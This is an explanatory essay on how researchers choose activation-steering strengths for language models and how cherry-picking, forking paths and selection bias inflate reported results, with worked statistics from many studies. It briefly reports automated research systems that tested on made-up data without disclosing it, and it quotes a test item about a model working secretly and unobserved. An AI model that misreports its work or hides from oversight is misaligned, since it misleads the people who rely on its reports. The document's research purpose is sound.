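Researchers must still tell a real observation from a fluke. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. On this view, cherry-picking does little harm when the pattern is rich enough. Robert Hooke needed no error bars when he saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, and his drawing of them would count as a discovery even if he had left out hundreds of dull specimens.

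The argument works well for the bridge. A model doesn't accidentally write a love story about a car longing to cross a particular bridge in answer to a general request, so a few such replies are enough to show that the feature affects the output. Reading can also expose a bad metric. The GPT-2-XL team tried having a language model rate how much each completion was about weddings, found that the ratings often seemed bad, and counted wedding words instead.

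But Olah and Jermyn add the condition that the structure must not come from somewhere else. Some methods for showing which parts of a picture a network uses produce detailed images, but most of the detail comes from the original picture. Steering has the same weakness, because a language model can write structured text about love, anger and weddings without it. When Turner and colleagues gave Llama-1-13B the prompt "I hate you because" with no steering, the completion included "I love you because your lies make me feel alive". A loving completion from the steered model is therefore much weaker evidence that steering worked than it looks on its own. The reader also needs to see unsteered outputs, and preferably outputs from a random vector of the same size.

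Olah and Jermyn are frank about the danger, and write that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research".

### From showing an effect to choosing a strength

Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that an effect exists. A researcher choosing α already believes the vector does something and wants to know whether 6 is better than 8. That depends on how often the effect appears at each strength and how much damage comes with it. Olah and Jermyn's example of a field maturing is the step from discovering cells to counting white blood cells in cancer research. A researcher can discover cells by looking at one slide, but counting them requires examining many.

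A reader can learn very little about failure rates from a handful of outputs. The middle column below gives the chance of seeing no bad outputs when one in ten is badly wrong at a given strength. The last column gives the highest true failure rate that would still produce a sample with no bad outputs at least one time in twenty.

| Outputs read, all of them fine | Chance of this if 10% are bad | Failure rate still plausible |
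|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3% |

So three good completions can't rule out a setting that fails more often than it works.

Comparing strengths is even harder. If the trait appears in 60% of outputs at α = 6 and 40% at α = 8, a researcher who reads three outputs from each will see more successes at α = 8 about 18% of the time and a tie about 28% of the time. With 100 outputs from each, α = 8 would come out ahead less than 1% of the time.

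Detecting the quarter-point side effects that Ong and colleagues measured takes even more reading. If the scores of individual outputs have a standard deviation of 0.7, a researcher needs to read roughly 120 outputs at each of two strengths for an 80% chance of detecting a shift that size. For 67 behaviours, that comes to about 16,000 outputs, which is more than anyone reads.

If nearly every output at α = 20 is gibberish, reading three is enough to rule that strength out. Choosing among the remaining strengths is harder, and that choice determines which strength the paper reports.

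### Errors that a quick reading misses

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found that some failures are not obvious even when they appear in the outputs, which makes the sample size matter more. They steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers toward a topic, a sentiment, a reading level or toxicity. They used thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, and strengths from −5 to 5. In most cases they evaluated each setting on 250 documents.

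Summary quality fell substantially beyond a strength of about 2 in either direction. At first, the models made up facts that fitted the target. A summary steered toward positive sentiment might include a happy event that was not in the article, and one steered toward negative sentiment might include an invented misfortune. At still higher strengths, the summaries became repetitive strings of words associated with the steering direction.

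That order is a problem for anyone who raises α until the text breaks and then backs off a little. Most readers watch for repetition, but at the setting just below the one where it starts, the model may already be making false statements in fluent prose. Someone who reads only the summary can't catch them. An invented detail may even make the setting look better, since an extra piece of good news makes the summary more positive, which is what the researcher asked for. Braun and colleagues saw this more with sentiment than with reading level, probably because a writer can simplify a sentence without adding anything to it.

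The same results suggest that reading outputs leads researchers to choose strengths that are too high. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. The reported spread across summaries was about 0.5 at the two lower settings and 0.1 at the highest. If that spread is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly normal, a steered summary is more positive than an unsteered one only about 65% of the time at a strength of 1, but about 96% of the time at 2. A person comparing a few pairs would probably conclude that 1 does little and 2 works. But in the eight-billion-weight Llama model, summaries began to match human-written references less closely at strengths above 1.5, and Braun and colleagues found smaller models less robust to strong steering.

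Reading is still needed alongside metrics. Braun and colleagues noticed the two stages by inspecting summaries, and they warn that their automated scores can't fully capture subtle factual errors. Measured toxicity in the eight-billion-weight model rose only at strengths of 2 and above, which could be mistaken for late success. Only reading the summaries showed that they had often collapsed into loops of toxic words, so the model was hardly writing toxic summaries at all. Reading helped when it meant comparing the text with the source document and looking for particular faults, which takes far longer than skimming for the trait.

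### Standards that change during the reading

A reader's idea of a good output can also change during grading. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied nine practitioners who graded language model outputs in order to build automated checks. The practitioners needed criteria before they could grade, but they revised them as they went, adding new ones when they met unexpected failures and reinterpreting old ones to fit what the model produced. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

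Much of this drift is learning, which is part of what Olah and Jermyn value in close reading. Nobody can list every way text might go wrong before seeing any. The study was also small and did not involve steering, so it doesn't show how far drift would move a chosen α. Still, drift can easily occur in the usual procedure. Someone who works upward from α = 2 and reaches gibberish at 12 may go back to 8 and accept its slightly odd answers, though they might have rejected the same answers at the start. Someone who starts at 8 has no gibberish to compare them with and may settle on 5. Both would report that they chose the strength by inspection. A simple check is to shuffle the outputs from all the strengths, hide the α values, and grade them all again with the final criteria.

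## How does choosing after looking inflate a result?

Hiding the strengths and regrading the outputs corrects for a reader's changing standards, but a strength can still score highest by luck. Any score from a small sample is partly luck, and the highest of several tends to be a lucky one. The chosen strength will therefore usually score lower on new outputs, even if every grade was fair.

Cherry-picking, p-hacking, forking paths and selection bias are different practices, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A researcher can avoid some of them and still report an inflated result.

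### Four practices that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a steering vector makes a model more polite. The researcher generates 30 completions at a strength of α = 6, shows the four most polite and calls them typical. This cherry-picking misleads readers about how often the vector works at that strength, even if the strength is a good choice.

Trying analyses until one succeeds is called fishing or p-hacking. For example, a researcher whose LLM judge finds no difference between steered and unsteered answers might try another judge, then leave out short answers, then look only at replies to complaints, and report the first comparison with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the steering vector has no effect. In five independent tests of a vector with no effect, the chance that at least one p-value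 falls below 0.05 is 23%.

A search like this can turn up an apparent effect where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard methods found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the analysis covered many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random instead of trained weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested many components of the activations at each layer. Some correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. A standard correction for the number of tests removes the effect.

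The problem of forking paths can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Suppose the researcher reads the outputs and notices more courtesy in replies to complaints than in factual answers. The difference makes sense, since a factual answer leaves little room for courtesy, so the researcher tests the vector only on complaints and reports the result. If the factual answers had looked more courteous, the researcher would have tested those instead and could have explained that choice just as well.

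Selection bias can arise even when a researcher hides no examples and abandons no analyses. If the researcher tests 20 strengths, scores them all by the same rule, and reports the best one's score as its success rate, that number is probably too high, because the researcher used the same score to choose the strength and to estimate its success rate.

### Why one analysis is enough

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why a researcher who ran a single test can have the same problem as one who ran many. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for the choices in the analysis, such as which cases to leave out and which groups to compare. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the p-value has its usual meaning. They are concerned with T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose choices depend on the data. A p-value describes what would happen over many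 repetitions of the experiment if there were no real effect, and in those repetitions, different data would have led to different tests.

In the politeness example, suppose the vector does nothing, and the researcher tests whichever of the two kinds of prompt looks more courteous. The result is significant if a test on either kind would have been significant, so the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, instead of 5%. With five kinds of prompt, the rate is 23%, the same as if the researcher had run all five tests and reported the best.

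Gelman and Loken's examples from psychology include two studies of the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in 2013. One reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink, and compared days 6–14 with all other days. The other reported effects on voting, and compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, leaving out the rest. The clothing researchers replied to criticism that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that the hypothesis didn't specify which days, colours or ages to count, so a result for pink alone would also have fitted it.

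Steering hypotheses are just as loose. "This vector makes the model more honest" doesn't specify a strength, a layer, a set of prompts or a judge.

Gelman and Loken add that choosing after looking matters much less when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. With noisy data, an effect can disappear entirely when the study is repeated. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), the published version of their essay, describes three psychologists who found that political extremists were more likely to see shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample with a fixed analysis. Based on the first estimate, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but it gave p = 0.59.

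### What it takes to detect cherry-picking

Readers may suspect that a paper's examples are flattering, but papers usually don't give enough information to prove it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) formally defines cherry-picking in another field. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed a model's decision, for example that a rejected applicant would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. Many such explanations can be true at once. In the paper's example, the lender gives this explanation while claiming to prefer ones with few changes, even though the applicant would also have got the loan if only her sex had been changed to male.

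The definition of cherry-picking starts with every explanation that the models and methods in use can produce for a given case. A utility function scores each one, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if any other ranks above it.

To check this, an auditor has to know which models, methods, utility function and tie-breaking rule were actually used. That is hard to establish, because a provider can look through the explanations, choose one and then announce a criterion that ranks it first, which Hinns and colleagues call omittance. In their worked example, one explanation ranks third by fewest changes and first by shortest overall distance. Both criteria are standard, so neither looks suspicious.

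Random variation also hides selection. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change any feature of the applicant, and the other had to avoid sensitive features such as sex. Avoiding sensitive features should take more changes, but in 25 pairs it took fewer on average.

For steering, the set would contain every completion the researcher generated, at every strength and with every random seed. Turner and colleagues printed the most compelling of three pairs of completions. This was cherry-picking in the everyday sense but not under the formal definition, because they stated their selection rule and followed it. It would have met the formal definition if they had presented the same pair as typical.

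A researcher who likes the outputs at α = 8 can look for a respectable rule that selects 8, such as "the highest strength with a coherence score above 3", and report that rule as the method without mentioning that they first picked 8 by reading the outputs.

### Counting the forks in one experiment

In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) describe an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella. They had a small Llama model write an endless sea story and used steering to make it calmer or stormier. Their search covered all 28 layers at eight strengths, from 5% to 50% of the typical activation size, for a total of 224 configurations. For each configuration, the model continued ten passages from the novella, five calm and five stormy, in both steering directions. This produced 20 texts per configuration and 4,480 in total.

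A probe, a simple model that predicts storminess from the activations, scored each text. An LLM judge also rated each text's coherence from 1 to 5. Wei and colleagues dropped the configurations whose coherence averaged 2.5 or lower. They kept eight of the rest, choosing those whose storm scores were closest to evenly spaced targets.

The search produced 4,480 texts, too many to read by hand, but only five for each combination of configuration, starting mood and direction. With so few samples, some of the eight winners may have landed close to their targets by luck. The starting passages also came from the same pools used to define the vector, so steering may have looked more effective than it would on other text.

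The figure of 224 covers only two choices, layer and strength. Suppose another team could reasonably have picked any of three coherence cut-offs, two judges, two definitions of a stormy passage and two sets of token positions. These options multiply the count by 24, to 5,376 possible analyses, and that total still leaves out the choices of sampling temperature, context length and random seeds.

In the same study, the choice of measure reversed a result. Wei and colleagues also built vectors to steer the model away from degenerate text. Measured with a probe, strong steering at middle layers worked from every starting passage. But an LLM judge rated 78% of continuations after degenerate passages as clean at the weakest strength and only 10% at the strongest. Someone who chose the strength using only the probe would have made the text worse.

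Wei and colleagues based their main claim on runs made after the search, not on the search itself. The artist who had defined the storm scale rated shuffled passages from these later runs, and for their best steering method, the ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the intended intensity.

### The best of twenty equal strengths

Selection bias is the easiest of these problems to calculate. Suppose a researcher tries 20 strengths, and the trait really appears in 30% of outputs at every one of them, so there is nothing to choose between them. The researcher judges 10 outputs at each. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one, is

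√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.145

or 14.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best strength should score about

30 + 1.87 × 14.5 ≈ 57%

The researcher would report a strength that works more than half the time, and the next batch of outputs would show about 30% again.

| Outputs per strength | Standard error | Expected score of the best of 20 |
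|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | 57% |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 42% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 39% |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 34% |

Quadrupling the number of outputs per strength halves the inflation. The number of strengths has a weaker effect. With 10 outputs each, the best of 5 strengths would appear to reach 47%, and the best of 100 would appear to reach 66%. A researcher who can judge only 200 outputs does better to test five strengths with 40 outputs each, in which case the best would appear to reach 38%.

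In practice, some strengths work more often than others, which reduces the inflation but adds the risk of choosing the wrong one. If one strength works 60% of the time, the other 19 each work 30% of the time, and each is tested on 10 outputs, the best strength gets the highest score alone in only 45% of searches. It ties for first in another 22% and scores below another strength in the remaining third.

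These figures assume that each strength gets its own independent outputs. Most researchers run the same prompts at every strength, which reduces the inflation from picking the best score. If the ten prompts happen to suit the trait, all 20 scores rise together, so this shared luck doesn't affect which strength wins. The inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two strengths. The best of 20 would then look like 49% at ρ = 0.5 and 39% at ρ = 0.9. But reusing the prompts doesn't remove the shared luck from the scores, so ten favourable prompts still make every strength look too good, including the winner.

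### Looks that nobody counts

To correct for selection, a researcher has to know how many strengths and outputs they considered, and informal reading leaves no record of this. Someone who tries α = 6, gets an odd completion and samples again has looked twice. If the trait appears 30% of the time and the researcher always resamples once after a failure, it will seem to appear 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²), even before they compare strengths. Changing to a prompt that "shows the effect better" or briefly trying the next layer also counts as another look. A week later, the researcher may have forgotten these extra looks and sincerely believe they only tried four strengths.

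Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, interviewed researchers about the analyses behind nine published studies and heard many similar accounts. One researcher had tried "three different settings" and kept the ones that "looked slightly better". Of the instances in which researchers had run alternative analyses, 45% were searches for a desired result and only 9% were systematic comparisons by an objective measure. The rest were checks of robustness or repairs to a plan that had failed. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so the percentages don't show how common the practice is, but these volunteers were willing to have their analysis scripts inspected and probably had less to hide than most researchers.

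Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, argue that looking at data is itself a form of analysis. When a statistician fits a model, its parameters adjust to the data, and if they have too much freedom, they overfit, meaning they also adjust to accidents of the sample. Someone browsing charts likewise revises their idea of what the data show after each one. Pu and Kay treat this mental model as the counterpart of the statistical model and conclude that it can overfit in the same way. Statisticians can limit a model's freedom and check it on other data, but most software for exploring data offers nothing similar for the analyst's impressions.

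In one experiment, people explored artificial datasets by eye. The experimenters had built the datasets, so they knew which patterns were real. On average, about 74% of the insights participants reported were false.

Reading steered outputs fits this description. After three completions at α = 6, a reader has a theory, perhaps that the model is polite but stiff, and reads the completions at α = 8 with it in mind. By the end, the reader's impression of the vector is fitted to a few particular prompts and samples. The 74% probably doesn't carry over, because the participants could look for any pattern among many variables, while someone reading for a single named trait has fewer ways to go wrong. But "I only looked" is still no defence, because the reading determined the reported strength even if the researcher never ran a test.

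### When AI agents do the searching

Time used to limit how many ways of analysing the data a researcher could try. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents datasets on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent received a short statement of belief on one side of the dispute and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It then fitted 100 statistical models, in ten rounds of ten, and chose one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

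Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing results from the same data. On immigration, the gap between the two camps was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes, the gap shrank but didn't close. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of the reports, and panels of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40 by majority vote.

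Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could trace where the gap came from. In the first round, the two camps got nearly identical results. The gap widened over the next nine rounds, as the agents used earlier results to choose what to try next, and widened again when each agent picked its final model. The best-of-twenty calculation covers only that final pick. When a researcher tries α = 4, then 6, then 7 because 6 looked promising, early luck also determines which strengths get tried.

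Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among the analyses someone could reasonably have run on the same data. They take the share of those analyses with results at least as extreme in the same direction, then double it to match the convention for two-sided p-values. If 40 of 4,000 reasonable analyses give an effect at least as large as the reported one, m is 0.02. For the immigration question, the agents produced 4,392 analyses that passed review, for about $100. Of the results that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from picking analyses at random.

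Miao and colleagues take the excess as a sign of selective reporting. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, so part of the excess may come from the agents' narrower range. In steering, a low m would be a sign that an effect depends on one particular strength, layer and judge. It would need careful interpretation, though, because a researcher who tunes α deliberately looks for an unusual setting, and a real effect will also have a low m if only a few strengths work.

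Without logs, readers can't see most of the paths. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined the code and reports of 223 analyses of one dataset, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. Each analysis tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The paper identified 3,946 decisions and grouped them into 777 options at 317 forks, only 17 of which were both common and contested. From the reports alone, it could recover about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. A reader who counts the forks in a steering paper from its methods section will probably miss many too.

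Automated systems can also bias a study before it begins by choosing easier datasets. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects. When the task description gave the best existing score for each dataset, one system's plans used datasets from the easiest of five groups 47% of the time, compared with 18% without the scores. Both systems sometimes ran their tests on part of the data, or on data they had made up, without disclosing this in their finished papers.

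An agent told to find a setting where a vector works could try hundreds of combinations overnight and write a sound-looking paper about one of them. It could also record every attempt, which few people do. Miao and colleagues conclude that agents make the garden of forking paths easier both to search and to audit. Auditing depends on someone keeping and publishing the logs.

### When exploration does no harm

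Nobody can know the right α for a new vector without trying some values, so researchers have to look at outputs before choosing. Gelman has since defended this kind of exploration, writing in *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* that "Forking paths are a good thing" and that the mistake is to choose just one. He recommends running all the comparisons of interest and fitting a multilevel model to the whole set, which pulls extreme results toward the average and pulls noisier ones further.

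Suppose 20 strengths are each scored on 10 outputs, and the scores average 30% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14.5 points. The true rates then have a variance of roughly 20² − 14.5², or 190, a little under half of the total of 400. Each strength's estimate therefore keeps a little under half of its score's distance from the average, so a strength that scored 60% gets an estimate of about 44%. If the scores had varied no more than noise predicts, every strength would get an estimate of about 30%. The method requires the scores of all the strengths tested, not only the highest.

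A common reply to worries about selection is that exploration is harmless if it is labelled as such, which is true if the researcher makes claims only about the outputs shown. Pu and Kay exempt tasks that don't involve generalising, such as searching listings for a house, where the buyer wants a suitable house and isn't trying to learn about the housing market. Similarly, an artist who wants one striking passage from a steered model can read a thousand and keep the best.

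Choosing a strength after looking at outputs does no damage when the effect is far too large for luck to explain. For example, no realistic number of looks could have produced the wedding vector's effect on GPT-2-XL by chance. The search is also harmless if the researcher then measures the chosen strength on new examples and reports only that measurement.

Saying that a strength was chosen by inspection does not help when readers use the reported number as an estimate. "We chose α = 6 by inspection, and it worked in 57% of cases" is honest, but in the example of the 20 equal strengths, 57% is 27 points too high. Gelman warns that research can be "honest, transparent, and useless" if the data are too noisy. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for researchers who answer that they "found what we found", since a paper should report what turned up. But those researchers have to give up the p-value,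 which assumes that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like.

Researchers often start from a strength that has worked before, and someone who copies α = 6 from a paper is unlikely to copy the label "chosen by inspection" with it.

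## Do chosen strengths hold up on new prompts?

A strength copied from a paper, such as α = 6, often fails on prompts that weren't tested in the paper. In the largest tests, the same vector moves the model toward the target behaviour on some prompts and away from it on others. These tests provide much less evidence about whether the strength was overfitted, because most of them either used a strength fixed in advance or didn't compare scores on the tuning prompts with scores on new ones.

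### Three causes of failure

Suppose a researcher tries ten strengths on 20 customer complaints and keeps the best one, which gives polite replies to 80% of them. On new prompts, only 50% of the replies are polite.

One possible cause is selection bias, if the winning strength scored well on those 20 complaints partly by luck. It may still be a reasonable strength, and tuning on more complaints would bring the reported score closer to the score it would get on new ones.

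The vector may also fail to represent the intended concept. If the polite examples used to build it were longer than the rude ones, it may encode length more than politeness. No strength will then work reliably, and more tuning data will not fix the problem, only give a more precise estimate of how badly the vector performs.

A chosen strength may also fail on new prompts because they really are different. A vector and a strength that suit complaints may not suit questions about tax. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts this even for a good vector, because the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt.

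Telling these causes apart takes several tests. If the score is 70% on fresh complaints and 50% on tax questions, selection bias explains roughly the first ten points of the drop, and the change in the kind of prompt explains the other 20. If no strength scores much better than the unsteered model on either set of prompts, the problem is the vector. Few studies include all of these tests, so most can identify only one or two of the causes.

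### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how steering affects individual examples. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them written by a language model to test for a particular trait. In one, the model answers yes or no to whether it would say, "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved." For each dataset, they built a vector from 40% of the examples, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 50%.

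For every test example, they took the logit of the answer that shows the trait and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They did this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope is how far one unit of strength moves the model toward the trait, and a negative slope means that steering pushes the wrong way. The average slope can be positive even when steering pushes the wrong way on many examples. If half the examples have a slope of 3 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 1.

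The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some negative ones. In some datasets, the examples formed two clusters, one with negative slopes, and in many of those datasets almost half the inputs moved the wrong way. Tuning a single strength can't fix this, because raising α pushes those inputs further in the wrong direction. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) proposes choosing the strength separately for each prompt so that fewer inputs move the wrong way.

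Part of the trouble came from the answer format. Some vectors worked much better when the trait answer was option B, and others when it was option A, even though Tan and colleagues had randomised its position, which should have prevented this. Many also worked better when the answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". A researcher whose few test prompts happened to have the trait answer in the favoured position would see excellent steering and have no reason to suspect a problem.

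Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions around the questions, for example by telling the model that humans were watching it. Vectors that worked with the original instructions usually worked with the new ones too. The rank correlation between their effects under the two sets of instructions was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, although the average effect was smaller with the new instructions, particularly in Qwen. Transfer was somewhat worse when the new instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. This is a drawback because people often steer a model to make it do something it normally doesn't do.

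These failures can't come from selection bias in the choice of strength, because Tan and colleagues never chose one. They computed each slope from all seven strengths, and other ranges gave the same overall trends. They did choose one layer per model, but when they repeated the layer search on the worst datasets, the best layer was the same for almost all of them. The failures must therefore come from the vectors or the prompts. The effect of the answer format is good evidence that some vectors carried something besides the concept. The same datasets also tended to be hard to steer in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77), so the problem is probably not specific to one model. In many datasets, however, most of the variation between examples remains unexplained.

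The pattern also appears in written responses. Sprejer and colleagues scored the behaviour in these responses from 1 to 5, and the scores clustered at the two ends. For most combinations of request and question, the method either worked completely or had no effect, so an average of 3.3 describes very few of the responses.

### From multiple choice to open answers

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, asked whether steering vectors that work on multiple-choice questions also work in ordinary conversation. They applied published difference-of-means vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat at a strength of 2. For each of their 50 open-ended prompts, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it. They measured how much steering changed the likelihood of each continuation.

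The changes were small and sometimes went the wrong way. The table shows them on a normalised logarithmic scale, for the quarter of continuations where the unsteered model was furthest from the desired behaviour. Successful steering would raise the first number and lower the second.

| Vector | Change in matching continuations | Change in opposing continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Against hallucination | +0.03 | −0.04 |
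| Toward accepting correction | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Toward short-sighted choices | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The vector for short-sighted choices made both kinds of continuation less likely. A different method, which adjusts selected attention heads to make the model more truthful, did better, with changes of +0.08 and −0.08. Pres and colleagues conclude that some interventions are less effective than earlier reports suggested.

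In one of their examples, the model's answer changed with the format of the prompt. They asked a model steered toward accepting correction whether it authorised a change that would make it speak more formally. It chose "yes" when the prompt listed "yes" and "no" as options, but without the options it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

Another example shows why one completion is weak evidence about a setting. A model steered toward short-sighted choices had to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year, and it chose to wait. At the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, whereas without steering "immediate" wasn't among the ten most likely words. Another random seed could easily have produced the opposite answer, and a reader would then have judged the same setting a success instead of a failure.

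The experiment by Pres and colleagues is good evidence that success on multiple-choice questions doesn't automatically carry over to open-ended prompts. It can't show why, because they changed the prompt format, the measure and the source of the text all at once, without retuning the strength. The vectors may have encoded something about answering multiple-choice questions, which the results of Tan and colleagues make plausible. Open-ended prompts may also need a different strength, or the new measure may be less sensitive.

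### What predicts whether a vector works

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations used to build the vector. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets of the same kind, using 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it. In most experiments they set the strength to 1. Steering moved about a third of the test examples the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset.

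Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would do well. The first is how closely the individual examples align in direction. Each pair of answers gives one difference between activations, and the vector is the average of these differences. Suppose two pairs give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it, where 1 means identical directions. If the pairs instead give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine similarity is only 0.32, so the vector describes neither pair well.

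The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. Braun and colleagues measured this with the discriminability index d′, the distance between the groups' averages along the steering direction divided by their typical spread. If both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, a cut-off halfway between them puts about 2% of activations on the wrong side at d′ = 4 and about 31% at d′ = 1. At d′ = 1, then, adding the vector moves activations along a direction that doesn't distinguish the behaviour very well.

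A researcher can calculate both numbers before generating any steered text, and could use them to discard an unpromising vector before tuning its strength. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives some support for using d′ beyond multiple-choice questions. It tested five behaviours in open-ended answers and found that, for most of them, the layers with the highest d′ were at or near the best layers for steering. This helps researchers choose a layer, but they still need another way to choose the strength.

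Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven formats of training prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they worked about equally well on average. Consistency depended more on the number of training examples. Vectors built from 5 to 30 examples differed greatly from one sample to the next, while those built from 200 or more were nearly identical. A vector built from a handful of prompts may therefore fail partly because of which prompts its maker happened to use.

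Braun's master's thesis on the same problem, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), argues that adding one fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours because the model doesn't represent them along a single straight line. The two predictors fit this explanation, though the evidence comes from one model and one steering method.

The strength was fixed at 1, so selection bias didn't affect the main results. This design is better than the other two at identifying vectors that don't carry the concept, but it can't show whether another strength would have suited a particular dataset better.

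*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) provides clearer evidence of real differences between prompts. The researchers tried to make models acknowledge, in their written reasoning, a cue in the prompt that had influenced the answer. They built vectors from several types of cue and several datasets, then tested each vector in its own setting and the others. In Gemma-3 12B, the effect depended mainly on where they applied the vector, and vectors did not work much better in the setting they came from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering worked consistently on only one dataset, GPQA, but vectors built from any of the datasets worked there. The same vector could fail on the dataset it came from and work on GPQA, so the difference lies in the prompts.

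### One strength under changed prompts

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering under conditions closer to practical use. They chose one strength for each model and method and kept it for every later test. The benchmark covers eight behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, and four ways of building a vector. All the questions are multiple choice, and the main score is the average probability of the target answer.

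A setting has to pass three tests:

- **Control:** the score must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15 over the unsteered model, with limits on accuracy and variance as well.
- **Preserved ability:** accuracy on four general benchmarks may fall by no more than two points.
- **Robustness:** the setting must keep at least 80% of its score under the worst of six changes. Four of them give the model a role, impose a conflicting rule, relabel the options or translate the question into Chinese. Another encodes the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The last rebuilds the vector from a fraction of the data.

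Ding and colleagues first searched for a good layer in each model, then searched for a fixed strength. For the difference of means, they tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 and chose 1 every time. For the other three methods, they tried 14 strengths from −2 to 24 and chose 20 for three of the models and 2 for Gemma-7B. In total, they tried 51 combinations of method and strength per model, not counting the search over layers.

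The benchmark's stated rule is to pick the strength with the highest combined score on separate calibration examples, and to prefer a stable region over an isolated peak when scores are close. An appendix describes a different aim, balancing the strength of steering against coherence. The pass thresholds were set by "qualitatively inspecting" development data, so even a benchmark meant to test reliability relied partly on judgement by eye. That judgement affects the verdicts. For example, on refusal, the difference of means raised Llama-2-7B's score by 0.12, which fails the threshold of 0.15 but would have passed one of 0.10.

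Refusal was the only behaviour tested under all six changes, and only for two methods. The probe method in the table trains a classifier to separate the two groups of activations and steers at right angles to the classifier's boundary.

| Model | Method | Score without steering | Score with steering | Change in ability (points) | Share of score kept in worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Difference of means | 0.65 | 0.77 | +1.5 | 66% |
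| Llama-2-7B | Probe | 0.65 | 0.77 | −11.3 | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B | Difference of means | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 64% |
| Llama-2-13B | Probe | 0.67 | 0.75 | −6.0 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Difference of means | 0.62 | 0.66 | −1.8 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.3 | 75% |
| Gemma-7B | Difference of means | 0.42 | 0.58 | +0.3 | 83% |
| Gemma-7B | Probe | 0.42 | 0.64 | −5.3 | 72% |

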